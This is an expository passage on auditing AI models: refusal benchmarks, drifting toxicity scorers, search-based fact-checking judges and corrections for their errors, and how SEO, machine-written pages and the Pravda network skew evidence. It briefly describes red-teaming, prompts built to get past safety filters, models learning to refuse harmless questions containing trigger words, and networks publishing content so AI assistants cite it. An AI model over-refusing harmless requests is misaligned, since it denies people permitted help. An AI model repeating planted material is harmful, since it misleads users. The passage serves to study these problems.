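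The low scores on the original requests were clearly a poor guide to how these models would handle other requests with the same aims. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the cues caused most of the refusals, but that is harder to establish because the rewriting changed the setting of the requests as well as the wording. The rewritten requests were also new, whereas the originals had been public for years.

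*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared public test prompts with and without trigger words and found that refusal rates differed by 0 percentage points in one model and 7 in another. The two papers tested different models, but together they suggest that trigger words explain only a small part of the jump in the table. A request can state a harmful aim clearly without them.

Models can learn to react to single words. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on 256 harmful requests and added an explicit refusal only to the roughly 51 that contained a chosen word, such as "kill" or "money". The models became less likely to answer harmless questions containing that word, while their answers to other questions hardly changed. An audit should therefore include harmless questions that contain alarming words. Otherwise, a model that has only learned to refuse requests containing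 certain words can get an excellent safety score.

### Errors in the scorer

A human can't read hundreds of thousands of responses, so most of these audits use an automatic scorer. The scorer's mistakes count toward the wrong-label term of the error formula.

Gehman and colleagues compared the Perspective API's toxicity ratings with their own judgments and found 88 percent agreement on 100 web documents but only 80 percent on 100 texts by GPT-2, an early language model. They also cite evidence that such tools overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority identities or is written in African American English.

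The tool that scores toxicity can also change after the test. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts with the Perspective API in February 2023. The number of openings scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. The highest of the four toxicity bands, which originally held 25,000 full sentences, now held 5,228.

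This affected published comparisons of models. Stanford researchers keep adding models to their benchmark, HELM, and had scored each model's responses when they added it. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored responses of all 37 models. The share of toxic responses changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7 to 9.0 percent.

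Research on reducing toxicity is especially vulnerable, because papers often copy the scores of older methods instead of recomputing them. Rescoring one method that was only a few months old lowered the average score of the most toxic continuation per prompt from 33.2 to 23.6 percent. A new method that produced identical text would have seemed to cut toxicity by almost 10 points.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the generated text, record the date of scoring and rescore older results before comparing them. For benchmarks that keep growing, they suggest rescoring a fixed control set whenever a new model is added, and rescoring everything if the control set's results have changed. Rescoring makes the scores comparable, but they can still all be wrong in the same way.

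False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that their two image classifiers wrongly flag about 9 percent of harmless pictures. If the classifiers miss no inappropriate pictures, Stable Diffusion's flagged rate of 39 percent on I2P corresponds to a true rate of about 33 percent, which is still high. With the strongest version of the researchers' safeguard, however, the classifiers flagged 9 percent of pictures, which could all be false alarms. *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) still used the same two classifiers to score I2P.

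One common method of scoring text responses counts a response as safe if it contains a standard refusal phrase such as "I cannot". *REFLECTOR* (2026) explains that this method counts unusual refusals as successful attacks and misses responses that give partial help. Language models can judge the content instead, but *Style Over Substance* (2026) reports that a change of style alone can reverse their verdicts.

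### Conversation logs and expert-written prompts

Taking prompts from logs of real conversations avoids relying on forums, but the results still depend on how the prompts are selected. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that April, gives results for two kinds of samples from its users' conversations. On difficult examples, chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, 17.8 percent of GPT-5.5's responses in the harassment category were unsafe. On a sample meant to represent ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056 percent of responses would potentially violate its harassment policy. The first rate is more than 300 times the second.

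The difficult examples are useful for comparing versions of a model because models fail enough of them to count. But the labels can still mislead. GPT-5.5 seemed to get worse on hate, as its share of safe responses fell from 94.3 to 86.8 percent. OpenAI investigated and found that the lower score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

To estimate ordinary use, OpenAI took conversations with the previous model, had GPT-5.5 write a new final response to each, and labeled the results automatically. Users may behave differently with a new model, and the earlier responses in each conversation still come from the old one. OpenAI says its estimates sometimes have significant biases. They also leave out the company's other safeguards, so the rate users see should be lower. Still, this method comes much closer to measuring ordinary use than any scraped set can.

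Outside auditors have to rely on public logs. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) used 254 harmful prompts from WildChat, a collection of 650,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. If a model refused all 254, its true failure rate on such prompts could still be as high as about 1.2 percent. The test also can't show how often people make such requests. If a model failed in 0.056 percent of responses in ordinary use, finding ten failures would take about 18,000 randomly chosen responses.

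Experts are more useful for finding how badly a model can fail. They can write requests for harms so rare or serious that a sample of ordinary conversations would probably miss them, and they can change tactics when the model refuses. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced a test based on StrongREJECT with longer conversations derived from red-teaming exercises, in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports safer responses to difficult requests from user conversations and human red-teaming.

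A failure rate on expert-written prompts depends on how skilled the experts were and how long they tried, so both should be reported with it. Publishing the prompts lets others check the result, but it also lets developers train on them. An auditor who plans to repeat the test should therefore keep some prompts private.

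## Using search results to decide what is true

People can usually tell whether a response to a red-teaming prompt is harmful just by reading it, but they can't tell that way whether a date in a biography is right. An auditor counting factual errors needs an answer key, and nobody has written one for free-form text. Many auditors now check each claim against search engine results instead.

### How SAFE checks a response

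The best-known system for checking facts against search results is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024 in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAFE's steps and tests it against a simpler method.

A language model first splits the response into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, for instance replacing "the film" with the film's title, and discards facts it classifies as irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, it does five rounds of search by default, writing a query, sending it to Google and reading the results in each round. Then it labels the fact as supported or not supported. Long responses usually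 contain hundreds of facts, and checking one response took about 28 minutes and cost 49 cents.

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with human annotators on about 16,000 facts and found that the two agreed 72 percent of the time, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking* describes the 100 as a random subset. The researchers called SAFE's performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the field's claims, replied that the word might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker".

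A rough calculation supports Marcus. If SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was right on about 93 percent of the facts (the 72 percent where they agreed, plus 76 percent of the remaining 28) and the annotators on at most 79 percent. A professional fact-checker would probably be wrong less than one time in five. Both figures are upper limits, because SAFE and the annotators can make the same mistake, and the sample included only cases where they disagreed. The whole comparison also relies on the judgments of whoever settled those 100 cases as its ground truth.

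Zhao and colleagues used stronger human labels. Three annotators with full internet access checked 786 facts from biographies, and the majority vote counted as correct. SAFE agreed with the majority on 84.5 percent of the facts. The researchers' own tool, BAFE, agreed on 89.3 percent, although it checks Wikipedia first and sends only one Google query for each fact that Wikipedia doesn't support. SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates, and Google's short snippets could lack context or mislead.

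BAFE counts any fact it can't support after both steps as a factual error. SAFE has the same weakness, since its "not supported" label covers both facts that a page contradicts and facts that no page mentions.

### What "supported" can mean

Suppose a model writes that a bridge opened in 1931. The claim is *true* if the bridge did open that year. It is *supported by a page* if one of the retrieved pages gives 1931, even if that page is wrong. It is *consistent with most pages* if more pages give 1931 than any other year, possibly because many of them copied the same mistake. It is *not found* if none of the pages mention the opening. A true-or-false verdict counts the second and third cases as true and the fourth as false.

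Zhao and colleagues give an example of the last error from FActScore, an older system that checks each fact against a single Wikipedia page. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly said that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Wikipedia's page about the film confirms this, but FActScore checked only the page about Flaherty and marked the fact unsupported.

A third label helps only if it is well defined. *ElementCheck* (2026) instructs its judge to use "not enough evidence" both when the search results don't cover part of a claim and when some results support it and others contradict it. Missing evidence calls for more searching, while conflicting evidence requires deciding which source to trust. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives conflicting evidence its own label and instructs the judge not to let repeated or copied passages outweigh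 a contradiction.

The choice of labels can change the result of an audit more than the choice of model. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media and split language models' answers to them into claims. Three professional annotators checked the claims against pages from 1,397 web domains, including those of government bodies, newspapers and listed companies. Of the 1,738 claims that evidence could in principle settle, the pages supported 929, contradicted 250 and did not settle 559. Only two claims had no pages at all, so empty searches do not explain the unsettled claims.

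An auditor could report three different error rates from those labels: 14 percent if only contradicted claims count as errors, 21 percent if the auditor leaves out the "not found" claims, and 47 percent if those claims count as false. Even if every label is right, the true rate could be anywhere from 14 to 47 percent.

### What search adds to an AI judge

Searching makes language models better judges in some tests. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of long factual answers and inserted errors by hand into one answer of each pair, so their answer key didn't depend on a search engine. GPT-4o picked the better answer 63 percent of the time when simply asked, and 81 percent of the time with a fact-checking tool based on SAFE.

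But a better prompt did almost as well. With longer instructions, including one to write its own answer first, GPT-4o reached 78 percent without searching, and the tool then added only 2 points. An audit that compared only the simple prompt with the tool would have credited searching with an 18-point gain, though the longer prompt achieved most of that gain without it.

Search results can also keep a model from overrating its own work. In *SAGE* (2025), GPT-3.5 gave its own answers to one set of questions an average score of 0.81 when it had no evidence and 0.64 when it could search. Comparing the answers with reference answers gave an average of 0.63. The last two averages nearly match, but individual verdicts may still have been wrong.

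Text shown alongside the evidence can also change the judge's verdict. Niwa and colleagues gave LLM-jp-4, a small open model, each claim with the passage that the annotators had relied on, and it labeled 54 percent of the claims as supported. When they added the original question and the full answer, the share rose to 93 percent, although the prompt told the model to judge only the claim. The model seems to have treated the answer being tested as evidence for its own claims. The added text had much less effect on GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5.

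### Judges that disagree

The clearest case of judges disagreeing over web evidence comes from an audit of GPTKB 2.0, a knowledge base of 38.4 million statements that researchers extracted from GPT-5.1. Each statement is a triple, such as "Calusa Beach, located in, Monroe County, Florida". Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, had three language models judge triples using web searches. These were some of their verdicts, in percent:

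| Judge | Search queries | True | Plausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | Fixed template | 79.9 | 0 | 19.9 |
| Opus 4.7 | Written by the judge | 76.2 | 19.2 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Written by the judge | 83.9 | 11.7 | 1.4 |

"Plausible" meant that a triple fit the web evidence but no source stated it directly. The judges roughly agree on how many triples are true but disagree about the rest. Llama-4-Scout seems to have marked as false many of the triples that the other two called plausible. If its rate of false verdicts held across the whole knowledge base, about 7.7 million statements would be false, compared with about 540,000 at Gemini's rate.

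Hu and colleagues conclude that judges need to write their own queries. They are probably right, but Llama-4-Scout is also a different model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the queries from that of the judge. Llama-4-Scout's figure is almost certainly too high, because one of the researchers checked 200 triples and found 2 percent false, and a second checked 100 of the same triples and found 1 percent false.

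When an AI judge also received a description of each triple's subject, it called 92.8 percent of triples true. The descriptions help the judge tell, for example, the city of Munich from the film *Munich*. But GPT-5.1 also wrote the descriptions, and Hu and colleagues warn that this could bias the judge.

*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) had a similar problem in its audit of Reddit Answers, which writes answers from Reddit comments. Two automatic checkers reviewed the same 2,000 claims. One found 28.8 percent unsupported and the other 11.0 percent. Both flagged 8.7 percent, and at least one flagged 31.1 percent. For comments that the system had retrieved but not quoted, the checkers agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Both found the highest share of unsupported claims in answers about finance, so a comparison between topics can be reliable even when the overall rate is unknown.

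It is more informative to record what kind of evidence supports each claim. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They checked whether each claim followed from a page cited next to it, from another cited page, from a page the chatbot had retrieved but not cited, or from none of these. For ChatGPT, the average factuality scores of these four groups were 3.47, 3.35, 3.33 and 2.84 respectively, on a scale up to 5.

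Claims with no supporting page scored clearly lowest, while claims with one scored about the same whether or not the chatbot had cited it. Some of the drop may reflect the judge's difficulty in confirming unsupported claims rather than actual errors. The judge's quality scores were within one point of the human annotators' scores only 67 to 77 percent of the time.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

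If an auditor knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, simple algebra can correct the total. Let $\theta$ be the true share of false claims and $p$ the share that the judge flags as false. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of false claims that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of true claims that it lets pass. Flagged claims are either false claims that the judge caught or true claims that it flagged by mistake:

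$$p=\text{sensitivity}\times\theta+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

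Suppose a judge flags 20 percent of claims as false, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The actual share of false claims is then $(0.2+0.9-1)/(0.8+0.9-1)=0.1/0.7$, or 14.3 percent. Out of 1,000 claims, 143 are false and 857 are true. The judge flags 114 of the false claims and 86 of the true ones, for a total of 200.

The auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from claims that people have labeled, and small errors in these estimates can greatly change the corrected rate. With 100 true claims in the labeled sample, an estimated specificity of 0.9 has a margin of error of about 0.06 either way. Over that range, the corrected rate in the example runs from 6 to 21 percent. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the corrected rate can even be negative if the judge flags fewer claims than expected from false alarms alone.

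### When the errors differ between models

A judge's error rates can be measured once and used for every model only if the judge makes the same mistakes at the same rates on all of them. Measuring the rates separately for each model is expensive because it requires more labeled claims, and Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim.

Suppose two models both make false claims 10 percent of the time, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.8 for both. Its specificity is 0.9 for the first model but 0.8 for the second, which writes about less familiar subjects. The judge flags 17 percent of the first model's claims and 26 percent of the second's. Correcting both figures with the judge's error rates on the first model gives 10 percent and 23 percent. This correction widens the gap between the models from 9 points to 13, even though they are equally accurate.

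This happens because the formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which statisticians call Youden's $J$. $J$ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by $J$ magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, and the effect is larger for worse judges.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a severe example of this, using biology questions from an exam with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. According to the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, Gemma was 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting the verdicts with shared error rates widened that false gap to 33.0 points, and the 95 percent interval for Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's was entirely below zero. The judge's $J$ was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

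Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake but gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A third method, PPI++, starts from people's labels on a sample of each model's own answers and relies less on the judge when the judge is poor. It correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, about three times its real size. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between the two values, and making weaker claims when $J$ is low or the difference is large.

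The same caution applies to comparing platforms in the study of donated conversations. To protect users' privacy, Amani and colleagues used each company's model to judge its own chatbot, so a difference between two chatbots' scores could come from the judges rather than the chatbots.

### Why obscure subjects suffer most

If a judge flags every claim it can't find as false, its specificity depends largely on how much information about the subject is on the web. The judge can easily confirm true claims about a famous physicist, but it may wrongly flag true claims about a minor official in a small town because the search returns no page containing them.

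*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) measured how quickly evidence becomes scarce as a model moves away from its first subject. GPT-5-mini wrote encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in each article to new subjects. Another model then checked the claims against Wikipedia. One link away from Bush, Wikipedia supported 94 percent of claims and neither supported nor contradicted 4 percent. Six links away, those figures were 56 and 43 percent. Wikipedia contradicted no more than 2 percent of claims at any distance. These figures cover only subjects with a Wikipedia page, and only half of the subjects six links away had one.

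An auditor who counted "not found" as "false" would conclude that the model's error rate had risen from 6 percent to 44 percent. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model isn't asserting more falsehoods about distant subjects, but their data don't establish that either, because an invented detail about an obscure person will seldom contradict anything in a short article. For subjects six links away, the share of true claims could be between 56 and 99 percent.

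This also affects comparisons between models. On subjects that three models had all listed, Wikipedia supported 88.6 percent of GPT-5-mini's claims and 79.1 percent of Llama-3.3-70B's. On subjects from each model's own list, the figures were 78.6 and 64.5 percent, so the gap grew from 9.5 points to 14.1. Llama may be less accurate on the less common subjects in its list, or Wikipedia may cover them less fully. Testing both models on the same subjects removes that ambiguity, but the auditor learns less about subjects that only one of them lists.

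The most direct fix is for people to investigate a random sample of the open claims, using archives, specialist books or other sources the search didn't reach. If they could settle 100 of the open claims from six links away, the 43-point range would shrink to about 4 points on either side of the estimate. Some claims will still be open, and the auditor should report their share separately.

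## Search engine optimization and machine-written pages

An auditor may find too few pages to check a claim about an obscure subject, but hundreds about a popular one, many of them written mainly to appear in search results. *Search engine optimization* (SEO) means shaping pages so that search engines rank them higher. Ranking bias can arise without anyone trying to influence the results, but SEO is deliberate. Because it changes pages and adds new ones, drawing pages at random from the index doesn't remove its effects. If a company publishes 1,000 near-identical mattress reviews to attract searches, a random sample will contain them in proportion to their number. In the error formula, SEO can skew the sample, and it can make labels wrong when the audit takes its correct answers from the pages.

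Much SEO is harmless. In *It’s the worst quality results on Google I’ve seen* (2024), Confino gives the example of people in the path of a hurricane, who need to find the National Weather Service quickly. Confino puts the size of the SEO industry in 2023 at $76 billion. By one estimate, at least 80 percent of web pages use some form of SEO, so an auditor can't simply exclude optimized pages.

### Product reviews

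Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, studied a kind of search in which site owners have an obvious motive. Many product reviews contain *affiliate links*, which earn the site a commission when readers follow them to a shop. The researchers wrote 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results from Startpage (which passes on Google's results), Bing and DuckDuckGo in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they sent the same queries to ChatNoir, a research engine that searches a stored collection of 200 million popular pages using the simple BM25 formula. These were the shares of pages, in percent:

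| Source of the pages | With affiliate links | Classified as reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29 | 54 |
| Bing | 42 | 59 |
| DuckDuckGo | 41 | 59 |
| ChatNoir | 18 | 39 |
| The stored collection as a whole | 2.35 | 7 |

The contrast between 29 and 2.35 percent looks dramatic, but a search for product reviews is bound to return more affiliate links than a random page has. ChatNoir is a fairer comparison, although it also found fewer reviews. Dividing the first column by the second gives 0.54 for Google and 0.46 for ChatNoir, so much of the gap between those two may simply reflect Google's greater skill at finding reviews. Bing's ratio is 0.71. (These ratios are rough, because pages that aren't reviews can have affiliate links too.)

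When results were averaged at each of the 20 positions, higher-ranked positions had more affiliate links and longer, more repetitive text, with an almost perfect correlation in each case. Individual pages vary far too much for their links to predict their rank. Still, an auditor who keeps only the first few results gets a more commercial and repetitive sample than one who keeps all 20.

Google's updates pushed spam sites out of the results, and affiliate pages then slowly became more common again until the next update. Bing made the largest change, with the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages (the 95th percentile) falling by almost 70 percent between February and August 2023. Two auditors who ran the same queries a few months apart could therefore have collected quite different pages.

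A Google spokesperson told Confino that the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and didn't reflect the overall quality of search. Google also pointed out that its results had improved during the year and were better than its competitors'. Both points are fair, and Bevendorff and colleagues call product search particularly vulnerable. Their percentages have little bearing on an audit of history questions but are relevant to an audit of shopping advice, though search engines have changed since 2023.

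Accepting only pages from trusted sites solves part of the problem. Confino describes publishers that lease part of their site to outside companies, which fill it with affiliate links. When the two lead researchers sorted the most common sites by hand, they sometimes disagreed about whether a site was a magazine or a content farm. They also found that some spam sites had probably been sold or hijacked, so a site's old reputation may no longer apply.

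### Pages written for AI answers

An AI assistant with web search retrieves pages and combines them into one answer. *Generative engine optimization* (GEO) means writing and placing pages so that these answers draw on them. A GEO vendor doesn't need human readers, as long as the assistant retrieves its pages.

In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped a network of accounts that publishes such pages in China. They invented a company, paid a vendor for two articles promoting it, and noted which accounts published them. They then looked up the other clients those accounts promoted, searched for more accounts promoting the same clients, and repeated the process. They counted an account as part of the network if it promoted several clients, shared copied titles with another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

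This led them to 3,755 accounts on three platforms. The 1,985 they analyzed had published 466,357 promotional articles. On Bilibili, the platform they studied most closely, the median account had nine followers. The share of promotional articles there that rank or recommend products grew from 16 percent in 2024 to 57 percent in 2025, as Chinese assistants were adding web search.

The researchers then asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Baidu's Wenxin, for recommendations in nine product categories that the network targets. Accounts in the network had written 4.5 percent of the 1,580 cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. The share rose to 7.2 percent when they added likely copies on other sites, and to 20 percent when they counted every page that named the client, though the last figure includes genuine coverage. Wenxin cited the network most, at 18 percent on the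 strictest count, while ChatGPT cited none of its accounts directly. The network's share is probably lower for ordinary questions, because the researchers asked only about categories it targets. But the study covered only one network and did not find all of its accounts, so the total share of such pages could be higher.

The articles' effect on the answers is less clear. In a second test with 14 questions, the assistants named the network's clients in 52 percent of answers and the leading brands in 68 percent. Clients that published more were not named more often, and some of them also had genuine coverage, so the articles may not have caused the mentions.

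The case of one bicycle brand shows how such articles could mislead a fact-checking judge. In the network, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming the brand, many of which called it the "king" in a hierarchy of one king and four queens. An article on the website PCauto, outside the mapped network, gave the same hierarchy and shared a passage of 2,630 characters with one of the network's articles. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers and cited both pages in one of them. A judge that checked only whether the cited pages supported the claim would have found two sources for it. (Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the brand's title to commercial promotion.)

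### Machine-written pages

Language models have made optimized pages easier to produce, but search optimization and machine authorship are separate issues. People wrote search spam long before these models existed, and someone can use a model to write an accurate page without thinking about search engines. Machine-written pages concern an auditor because the model under test may share the tendencies and factual errors of the model that wrote them.

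Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, measured how often AI search tools cite AI-generated pages. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They could extract text from 19,154 of the cited sources, and the detector Pangram flagged 16 percent of these as AI-generated. The flagged share was 27.8 percent for Copilot, 14.7 for Gemini, 9.4 for Perplexity and 7.3 for ChatGPT.

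The true share is probably higher. Pangram correctly classified all 200 human-written texts, but it missed 33 of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If all 105 were machine-written, the detector's sensitivity is about 0.69. Assuming no false alarms, the correction for imperfect judges gives $0.16/0.69$, or about 23 percent. This estimate is rough because the articles came from only seven sites and the detector may do better or worse on other kinds of page.

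Restricting an audit to official sites wouldn't remove machine-written pages. The detector flagged sources on government domains, including the US archive of medical research papers, though a paper's findings aren't false just because AI helped with the wording. Another frequently cited site, factually.co, is a self-described "AI-powered research tool". An auditor who checks a model's claim against that site may be comparing one model's output with another's.

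In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), Yu, Kim and Kim tested what happens to search as machine-written pages accumulate. They took 1,000 questions with reference answers that people had validated, and retrieved ten pages for each from Google. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then played an SEO specialist and wrote 20 new pages per question by combining the originals and working in their distinctive keywords. The researchers added these pages one at a time and recorded how many reached the top ten. They ranked pages once with BM25 and once with GPT-5-nano. These were the results, in percent:

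| Machine-written share of all pages | Share of top ten, BM25 | Share of top ten, GPT-5-nano | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 68.2 | 68.4 |
| 33 | 42.9 | 45.1 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| 50 | 68.1 | 76.0 | 69.1 | 70.9 |
| 67 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 67.7 | 70.2 |

The machine-written pages were overrepresented in the top ten, yet accuracy barely changed, which is unsurprising because 66.8 percent of them were correct, compared with 51.7 percent of the Google results. Their keywords probably explain most of their success, since BM25, which only compares words, ranked them about as highly as GPT-5-nano, which might have been biased toward text like its own. Some of the original pages may also have been machine-written, so the true starting share could be above zero.

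In a second experiment, the model wrote misleading pages without seeing the originals. When these pages were two-thirds of the collection, they made up 19 percent of the top ten results under BM25 and about 0.1 percent when GPT-5-nano did the ranking. With BM25, the share of correct answers fell from 68.2 to 65.6 percent. The paper attributes the suppression of adversarial pages to language-model rankers, but the misleading pages also lacked material and keywords from pages that already ranked well, which would have given them an advantage. Carefully optimized pages with false claims might rank higher.

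The experiment is itself circular, because GPT-5-nano wrote the pages, helped to rank them and answered the questions, and GPT-5-mini, a larger model from the same family, judged the answers. Using a stronger judge may reduce bias toward a model's own writing, but models from the same family can still share mistakes. The human-validated answers limit this problem because they gave the judge a reference from outside that family. An audit that takes its answers from the web may lack such a reference.

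The effect on a score can be large. Imagine a model whose claims are false 10 percent of the time, and a judge that passes a claim if any of five pages states it. Each page that a person wrote has a 1 percent chance of repeating a given false claim. If people wrote all the pages and their errors are independent, the judge passes about 5 percent of the false claims and reports an error rate of 9.5 percent. Now let one page in five come from a related model, with a 60 percent chance of repeating the same false claim. The chance that a randomly chosen page repeats it becomes

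$$0.2\times0.60+0.8\times0.01=0.128,$$

and the chance that at least one of five does is $1-0.872^5$, or about 50 percent. The reported error rate falls to 5 percent, though the model is no more accurate. An equally accurate model whose mistakes are absent from the machine-written pages would still score about 9.5 percent and look almost twice as unreliable.

### Data voids and the Pravda network

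A few bad pages matter most when a search finds little else. A *data void* is a topic on which searches return few results from legitimate sources, as Maristany de las Casas (2025) explains in *Talking points*. The best-known dispute about data voids and AI concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false stories from the network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the stories 33 percent of the time. According to the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard wrote an innocent, a leading and a malign prompt for each of 15 false stories, and received 450 responses. The chatbots debunked the story in 48 percent of them and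 gave no answer in 18 percent.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on the language model TildeOpen, cites this result as a reason for filtering Russian-language training data more strictly.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed both the figure and the explanation. They objected that NewsGuard didn't publish its full prompts or coding rules, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counted some responses that flagged a claim as disinformation as repeating it. In their own test, they put 13 prompts to each of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 5 percent of the 416 responses supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared in 34 responses (8 percent), and only four of those responses used the sites to support a false claim.

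The choice of prompts explains part of the difference. Five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard, another five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, and three concerned broad claims that reputable media had already debunked. All 34 citations came from the ten narrower prompts, which had a citation rate of 10.6 percent, so a different mix would have produced a different total. The effective sample is also smaller than 416 responses, because it covers only 13 prompts and most of the chatbots gave much the same response each time.

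Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the citations reflect data voids rather than "LLM grooming", the deliberate seeding of falsehoods for language models to absorb. Their data fit that explanation but don't rule out grooming, because a network that deliberately flooded the web could also be cited only on subjects that nobody else covered. Riddle, a site that covers Russian affairs, likewise argues that the findings are compatible with the broader trend NewsGuard identified.

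Rates in more recent tests also vary widely with the topic. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the think tank Demos analyzed 3,000 answers from five models and found that about one in six supported or amplified claims from a sanctioned Russian organization. For Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), researchers chose topics with a demonstrated data void. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70 percent of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71 percent. These figures show that recent models are still vulnerable on such topics, but they don't measure how often ordinary users encounter the problem.

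An auditor who checks a claim by searching the web faces the same danger as the chatbot. If the only pages about an alleged laboratory come from one propaganda network, the auditor will mark the claim as supported, whether the network set out to influence AI models or merely filled a gap in coverage.

### How many sources ten pages are worth

Agreement between pages is reassuring only if they could have made their mistakes separately. Let $n$ pages be equally reliable, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of their average error is $1+(n-1)\rho$ times what it would be if the pages were independent. They therefore carry the weight of

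$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent sources. For ten pages with a correlation of 0.5, this is $10/(1+9\times0.5)$, or about 1.8. Adding pages hardly helps, because the result can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 2 in this case.

Copying produces this kind of correlation. Take a yes-or-no question on which each page has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. Half the time all ten pages copy a single origin, and half the time their writers work independently, so the correlation is exactly 0.5. The chance that all ten are wrong is

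$$0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.2^{10}\approx0.10,$$

compared with about one in ten million if the writers always worked independently. The chance that all ten are right is about 0.45. So when ten pages agree, they are wrong about 18 percent of the time ($0.10/0.55$), which is hardly better than relying on one page.

Auditors rarely know how correlated the sites' errors are, but they can estimate this by checking the same sites against facts they have already established and counting how often two sites share an error. They should do this separately for each subject, since sites that copy one another's product rankings may report election results independently.

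Pages on very different sites can also share an origin. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors used Pravda sites as sources. A judge that finds a claim on both Wikipedia and a news site may therefore count one Pravda article twice.

### Tracing claims to their origin

The remedy is to count original sources instead of pages. For each claim, the auditor follows links and quotations back to the first report, study or official record, and counts everything that depends on it as one source. Tang and colleagues similarly recommend that AI assistants merge near-identical pages before writing an answer. In the network they mapped, 14 percent of the article titles they compared were nearly identical to a title on another account. Some pairs of accounts regularly copied each other across platforms, typically within about half an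 hour.

Merging near-copies misses pages that reuse information in different words. In the first experiment by Yu and colleagues, the 20 machine-written pages for each question contained different text but drew on the same ten originals. Counting the 20 pages and the ten originals as 30 separate sources would have been wrong, even if no two pages looked alike.

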